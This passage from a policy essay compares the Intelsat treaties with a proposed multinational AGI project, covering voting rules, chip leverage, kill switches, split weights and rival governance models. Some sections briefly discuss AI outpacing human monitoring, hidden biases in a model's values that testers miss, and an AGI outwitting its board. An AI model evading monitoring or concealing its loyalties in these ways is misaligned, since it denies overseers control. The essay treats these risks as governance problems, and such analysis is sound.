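The "binding agreement" is the hardest step, because no court or outside state could make the project renegotiate if it had become powerful enough to be a world government. The agreement would have to be enforced through the project's own arrangements, such as the kill switches, the divided weights and instructions to the AGI that its owners could not change alone. The case for interim terms is therefore strongest in the scenario where an ordinary treaty promise would be least reliable. If AI progress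 were slower, the promise would be easier to enforce, but there would be less need to treat the treaty as a constitution.

The same note recommends fixed voting weights. It rejects one vote per country because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. It rejects one vote per person because, after AGI, a country could increase its population very rapidly with digital citizens or artificial wombs, and the fastest-growing country could take control. Intelsat instead moved from fixed quotas to shares based on use. Use would be an equally risky basis for votes in an AGI project, since a government could run more AI to gain votes. But fixed weights would gradually stop matching the distribution of people and interests, as Intelsat's quotas stopped matching traffic. The note acknowledges this tension, which is another reason it favors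 a renegotiation.

### The three sets of terms

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive arrangements, 1971 | Intelsat for AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding group | 19 expected signatories | Open to all interim members | Nine countries |
| Basis of shares | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use, recalculated every year | Fixed by the treaty, with 23 percent for sale |
| American vote | 61 percent, with a floor just above 50 | At most 40 percent | 52 percent, and more until others hold voting shares |
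| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Same rule as major ones, except for procedure | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | Largest vote plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes and four governors, or all but three governors | Two-thirds of votes; the main text adds six of nine founders |
| Who runs the work | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive | Contracted AI companies, with no named manager |
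| Activity outside the organisation | Oral understanding against rival satellites | Duty to consult | Large training runs need approval |
| Next set of terms | Report, then a conference called by the United States | No planned renegotiation | Due within five years of AGI or in 2045 |

The 2026 design takes its voting structure almost entirely from the interim agreements. It is much stricter about activity outside the organisation than either Intelsat treaty was, and vaguer about its own replacement than the 1964 treaty was.

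### How governments might come to agree

MacAskill imagines that campaigners inside the United States would persuade its government to open talks. Meanwhile, a few other democracies would form a coalition to bargain together and restrain American power, as the European governments tried to do from 1963. The coalition would reach an agreement with the United States and then invite other countries to join.

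He thinks the United States would gain enough to accept. Its partners would share the cost and supply researchers, and the project could secure priority for the most advanced chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets or start a rival programme modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer. He suggests these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under the design.

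MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because they would pay more for one and other governments would make more serious threats. If they thought AI was only as important as electricity or the internet, the main attraction would be sharing the cost. He thinks leaders are more likely to hold this second view, or something near it.

### How far the idea has travelled

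Few people have taken up the plan. As of December 2026, no government or AI company appears to have adopted it or proposed negotiations based on it. MacAskill posted the design on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one copy of the discussion shows a single reply, a summary generated by the forum's software. Hadshar also discussed the series on Forethought's podcast, which presented the model as a way of treating AGI as commercial infrastructure.

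When Forethought published its notes in January 2026, it also did not currently plan to pursue that line of research further. MacAskill still tentatively favoured an international project then, but wrote in a footnote that he had become more hesitant since first writing the design. He now thought it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems do what their developers intend. The articles listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page from February to June 2026 are mostly about other subjects, including the character of AI systems and moral philosophy. A summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the joint project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, and not necessarily the ideal.

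Bostrom (2025), the most prominent scholar to discuss the proposal, recommends a different plan, in which people and governments around the world would buy shares in AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents the Intelsat model as one of the main alternatives to that plan, alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, which compares these plans, rates the existing companies' likely openness to an Intelsat for AGI as "Low", the same as for the other two government models. Many of its ratings are the compiler's judgement, so this one is an informed guess, not a survey of the companies.

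In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. He wrote the paper in September 2024, before Forethought's report, and drew mainly on the institutions that govern nuclear energy. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, scale up gradually and only later absorb the remaining projects, so members could judge the arrangement before committing most of their money. This could serve some of the same purposes as Intelsat's interim terms.

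Work on limiting AI development also considers joint projects, usually at a later stage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one possible condition for relaxing international restrictions. It warns that creating one would need "a perhaps unprecedented level of international coordination", and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from a council of the United States and China that can act only by consensus, rather than a founding group of American allies and a 52 percent American vote.

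## Which parts of the precedent carry over to AGI

In 1964 both the Americans and the Europeans expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise of a later renegotiation valuable to the Europeans. If AI systems help to build their own successors, the leading country's advantage could instead grow during the interim period. Its partners would then be weaker at the second negotiation than at the first. If the old terms also stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, as under the 1964 agreement, the leader would benefit from delaying a settlement.

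### Would chips give the allies enough leverage?

Forethought's main answer to this problem is that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips. Forethought calls both companies currently irreplaceable.

The allies' leverage from chips might not last as long as the leverage Intelsat's partners had from earth stations. Every international call still needed a foreign station in 1973, as it had in 1965, but a chip keeps working after relations between its buyer and supplier break down. Forethought accepts that the United States could stop depending on its allies if it built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

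The harm an embargo would do depends on how fast the project needs to add chips. If the project planned to double its stock every year, a one-year embargo would leave it with half the chips it had planned for, and a two-year embargo with a quarter. An embargo would do much less harm if the project could improve its models mainly through better methods on the chips it already had.

Some recent evidence suggests that methods matter a great deal. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. These findings don't show how long Anthropic could keep up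 the pace if its supply of chips stopped.

Only some of the allies have this leverage. Of the eight founders that would join the United States in Forethought's design, only four are included for their role in making chips. Taiwan has the chip factories but would not be a founder, and it relies on American support against China.

The design might also lead the allies to give up their leverage at the start. Forethought lists the allies' commitments to supply chips as one reason for the United States to join, and suggests that they might even guarantee to sell the most advanced chips only to the project. Forethought's companion note on world government says that threats to withhold chipmaking components can restrain a leading country, but are less likely to work against a consortium that contains the whole supply chain. Allies that had signed the guarantee would therefore have little to threaten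 with when the interim terms ran out. They could make their supply commitments expire on the same day as the interim terms, but the draft treaty has no such clause.

Forethought also argues that the value of AGI makes agreement easier. Its 2025 report puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do every kind of work. Even a small share might be worth so much that allies would accept terms they would otherwise refuse. This potential value makes them more likely to join, but it also gives them more to lose if the later talks break down. If allies had more bargaining power, founding the project might also take longer, because Forethought thinks the unequal bargaining of 1964 was part of the reason Intelsat took only two years to found.

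### Early choices that last

The Interim Committee's most important early choice was the type of satellite. Earth stations built for synchronous satellites made a change of orbit expensive, but Intelsat ordered four generations of satellites between 1964 and 1968, so the members had several chances to reconsider the design. A bad choice would have cost them money but would not have decided who had power at the renegotiation.

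An AGI project would choose what its AI is trained to value and when to put it to use. Forethought's draft treaty classes both choices as major decisions. Members would agree on limits to the AI's "constitution", the document that sets out how it should behave, and one limit should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But the board's authority over the AI would extend to later systems the AI helped to build. An interim board that used this authority in its own favour could leave the partners with very little to renegotiate.

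Under the interim agreements, Comsat could not choose the type of satellite alone, because the decision required votes from other members. The AGI design copies this protection for decisions about the AI's values and deployment. It should not copy the rule that reduced the votes needed once a deadlock had lasted sixty days, because a government that wanted a long series of safety tests would lose some of its power to block a decision while the tests were still running.

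The list of major decisions also omits starting to train a new model, though it includes deploying a model and releasing its weights. The draft leaves training to a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for building more capable models. Approving the policy would take two-thirds of the votes, but starting each training run under it would apparently take only a simple majority, which the United States holds alone.

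Much of the danger may come before deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that someone could steal a model its developers were using only internally, or the model could speed up AI research until people could no longer monitor it. The paper, which is about a purely American government project, recommends formal checkpoints at which the developers must make a positive case for safety before going on. If "deploy" in the draft treaty means only release to customers, the project could use one model to design the next without any ally's consent.

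Partners would also find it harder to check an AI's values than a satellite's design. Comsat's partners could nominate technicians to help assess designs, and everyone knew when a satellite failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that an AI's behaviour emerges from automated training, which sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Engineers therefore cannot inspect and correct it as they would lines of code. Researchers can sometimes connect features of those weights with particular inputs, but they are far from being able to read a model's values. The founders could agree on a constitution and still not know whether the model followed it, because a bias towards one member might appear only in situations that the testers had not thought of.

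Releasing the weights is the hardest choice to reverse, because no later vote can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Kill switches and split weights

Comsat's partners put pressure on it through ordinary business decisions. They could send more calls by undersea cable or decline to contribute above the first $200 million, and they could do a little of either without breaking up the organisation. A kill switch that stops or destroys a data centre is much blunter. An ally might use it if the United States seized the project, but would be unlikely to use it in a dispute over prices or the timing of the renegotiation.

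Bostrom describes a version that is easier to share and doesn't require destroying any chips. Each of *M* countries has a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running as long as they receive messages from at least *N* countries, so *M* − *N* + 1 countries can stop them by staying silent. If the eight allies had the keys and *N* were 3, six of them would have to stay silent to halt the project. If *N* were 8, any one of them could halt it. The machines can start again once the dispute is over.

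But a government that controls a building can eventually replace the equipment inside it. Half of the project's computing capacity would be on American soil, where the switch might give the allies only a delay. Controls built into the chips would be harder to remove than a device attached to the data centre, but Hastings-Woodhouse treats them as an unfinished technology for a government project to explore. Neither Bostrom nor Forethought reports a test of a shared kill switch in a working data centre.

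The mathematics of splitting the weights is better established, but Shamir's method protects them only in storage. Computers need the weights in usable form to run a model, and they change the weights continuously during training. Once six founders had unlocked a model for daily use, the data centres, including the American ones, would hold a working copy. Secure hardware might keep that copy from the people running the data centres, but the founders would have to trust the hardware to withstand a government with physical access to it. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

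The two safeguards also have to work together. A kill switch stops the project's chips but doesn't erase a copy of the weights already taken elsewhere. Almost all advanced AI chips are privately owned, according to Forethought, and many of the owners are American companies. A government that had taken a copy might be able to run it in commercial data centres that no ally could switch off.

Putting half of the computing capacity in allied countries needs no new technology, and an ally can cut the power to a building on its own territory. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries so that, as a last resort, their governments could seize them if Washington broke the agreement. This resembles the partners' control of earth stations, but the allies would have less leverage. An earth station was useless to Comsat once its owner stopped cooperating, while the American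 data centres could keep running without the foreign ones. The allies could make an American takeover of the project slower and more expensive, but there is little evidence that they could prevent it.

### Military value and secrecy

Satellites had military uses, but armed forces could build their own classified systems and leave Intelsat to carry telephone calls. Even then, according to Forethought, American rules on exporting military technology made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those systems. An AGI project could not separate military and civilian uses so easily, since a model that writes software for a bank might also be able to plan a cyberattack. Forethought also expects AGI to matter for intelligence, strategic planning, drones and weapons research. It concedes that the United States might be unwilling or legally unable to share such a system.

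Bostrom gives an example of the United States breaking a promise to its partners once it no longer needed them. Britain and, to a lesser extent, Canada worked with the United States on the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946, after the project had succeeded, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the allies off from the technology they had helped to develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense. Bostrom thinks a treaty ratified by the Senate gives partners somewhat more assurance than these less formal agreements did, but an AGI project could also reach a point where the United States no longer needs its partners.

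Forethought's 2025 report says the project would still be feasible if limited to the Five Eyes. Its 2026 design adds the four chipmaking countries, so that claim now covers only five of the nine founders. The allies Washington trusts most with secrets are not the ones with the most control over chips, so a founding group chosen for one purpose will be poorly suited to the other.

Forethought also mentions possible developments in AI, such as AI monitoring how members used the models, or defensive uses arriving before offensive ones. These would make sharing easier, but governments could not count on them when they signed.

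A reader of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard or impossible in a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. A reply argued that some spread is good because it stops any one country from becoming too powerful. It recommended keeping the membership small, setting strict security rules for contractors, and having member governments protect the companies on their territory. The project could also share less than Intelsat did, for example by giving each founder only an encrypted part of the weights. Countries in the project would have less reason to build rival systems and publish them.

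This last argument is plausible but difficult to test. Forethought also lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of involving more governments. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. An international project would give more people access to the secrets, but it could also give the developers protection they now lack.

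Sharing less technology would remove one of the main reasons Europeans joined Intelsat. The draft AGI treaty does not promise members any technical information, so the allies would be buying a share in a technology they might never learn to build.

### The laboratories and open global investment

Congress created Comsat to join an international system, and the company had no earlier business to protect. Today's leading AI companies are closer to the position of AT&T, which had its own satellite plans before Congress gave the job to Comsat. But AT&T kept its telephone business and could buy shares in Comsat, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would have no comparable business to fall back on if an international project took over advanced AI development.

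Governments also had more experience with satellites than they have with AI. According to Forethought, they had treated communications networks as a strategic asset for at least half a century. Forethought expects governments to become more involved in AI because of its cost, energy needs, military value and dangers. One sign of this is a White House accord that advocated placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic's chief executive welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). But inspecting private companies involves governments much less than owning them or hiring them as contractors would.

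Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, read literally, would already let the US president direct scarce computing resources to a government project, which could in practice end large training runs elsewhere. Whether the Act allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The main rival proposal, Bostrom's open global investment model, would leave the companies in place. One or more AI companies would build AGI under government regulation, and investors from all over the world would buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. In one version, a single "AGI Corp" absorbs its competitors and has several classes of shares. Everyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework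 for responsible AI. No country could buy more than some high limit, such as 20 percent.

Bostrom thinks this model suits a world in which AGI may come soon. Today's AI industry already roughly follows it, so governments would not have to negotiate a treaty before work began. Private investors could supply the money, whereas many governments might struggle to pay for their part of an international project. Bostrom also expects existing AI companies to prefer this model, because they would rather run their own projects than win contracts from an international body.

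Bostrom suspects that foreign participants in this model might be safer holding shares than relying on a treaty. In American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and this protects foreign shareholders too.

A guarantee of compensation seems enough for an investor who wants money, but it is less persuasive for an allied government that wants to influence how AGI behaves. If the United States seized AGI Corp and paid the shareholders in full, it would still have the AGI. Britain's main loss in 1946 was access to nuclear technology, which compensation would not have restored.

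Bostrom argues that his model has an additional safeguard, because both the company and its host government can refuse to develop or deploy a dangerous system. If the United States hosted the project, however, both would be American. The allies could vote their shares, but shareholders with different priorities might outvote them, and the American government could overrule all the shareholders by regulation. Forethought's design gives the allies a vote on a few major decisions, provided that the final treaty keeps the rule requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

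Bostrom makes two fairness arguments for global share ownership over a purely American AGI project. The first is that an American project would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. On a scale where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the inequality of an American project at about 0.96 and that of global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison doesn't settle the case against Intelsat for AGI, because that project would give part of its equity to countries in good standing. The second argument is that anyone with savings could buy a share and gain some influence. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence individually, though their governments or charities could invest for them.

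Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to the paper. One, who said they had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the dangers of AI, argued that the model would legitimise enormous gains for founders and investors who had made those dangers worse. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. Another reader worried that the people who run a company can use it for their own ends. Bostrom answered that officials can misuse their positions too.

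Forethought's note on world government puts the worry about company control more strongly, arguing that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. The note also predicts that a government would step in before a private company became that powerful, and would then set up its own project in a hurry and without allies. If so, open investment might lead to the purely American project that both proposals are meant to avoid.

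The two models could also be used in sequence. Bostrom suggests starting with a company and adding a treaty when governments are ready, which is roughly what happened with Comsat. The allies that joined Intelsat in August 1964 had to accept Comsat, which was already at work, as its manager. Bostrom's sequence would save time at the start, but it would probably leave the allies less able to change the company when they began to negotiate.

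### How much time there would be

Intelsat took two years to found and another eight and a half to bring its definitive terms into force. METR's findings give a rough idea of how much AI might change over similar periods. The estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before comes with a wide range. Lorica reports that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If the pace stayed constant, the two periods would contain this much progress, measured in years at the earlier pace:

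| Pace compared with before | In two years | In eight and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.8 years | 11.9 years |
| 2 times | 4 years | 17 years |
| 2.9 times | 5.8 years | 24.7 years |

The estimates mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to harder real-world work. They could also be too low, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

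Governments negotiating a treaty would know less than the companies do about how close AGI is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In 1964 Intelsat's partners could argue about quotas using traffic estimates that an international committee had prepared, but an ally bargaining over AGI might have to rely on the leading country's own account of how close it was.

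An expert committee would face the same problem if it had to decide when AGI had arrived and the five years for agreeing on definitive terms had begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how difficult such judgements already are. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with extensive private data, the reviewers could not settle the question. A committee whose decision would end an American majority would face far more pressure.

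An AGI project would also have little room to slow down if a rival were close behind. Intelsat had no close rival in its early years, since the Soviet Union didn't set up Intersputnik until 1971. Forethought wants a project to be able to pause for a few months at a critical stage. If the project were only a few months ahead, one such pause could use up its lead unless the rival paused too.

Forethought hopes that much larger training runs would widen the lead. But the main penalty it proposes for countries outside the agreement is the loss of trade in AI, which would be a weaker threat if they could download a capable model for free. A narrow lead would also help the allies bargain, because the United States would have more reason to want their money, chips and researchers, and less reason to assume that its advantage would keep growing.

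Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has become more worried about the pace of AI development. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His November essay proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The news site Axios reported on the essay and, the same day, reported that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

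Amodei's plan relies on regulating companies at home, coordinating with China on safety and keeping export controls on chips, and does not include a joint international project. He opposes a general pause, arguing that it would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could be valuable for testing, but covering the two years in which Intelsat was founded would take eight consecutive 90-day waits.

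A note in Forethought's series proposes a quicker procedure. Once AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would stop its most advanced AI development for a month and call other countries to a convention to draft treaties. The note expresses uncertainty about whether the enforcement and technical details would work. Intelsat's members needed 27 months to agree on their definitive terms, even though these covered a single industry and the Interim Committee had already spent months preparing the options.

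A new project might still complete the first stage faster than Intelsat did. When Britain and Canada asked for talks in 1962, American officials had no plan. MacAskill wrote a draft treaty partly to give governments something to work from if political opinion changed suddenly. The 1964 agreements came into force on the day they opened for signature, so ratification did not delay the start. A small group of governments with a prepared text could perhaps begin within months. The definitive terms would take longer, and the members would have to negotiate them while the project's models were improving.
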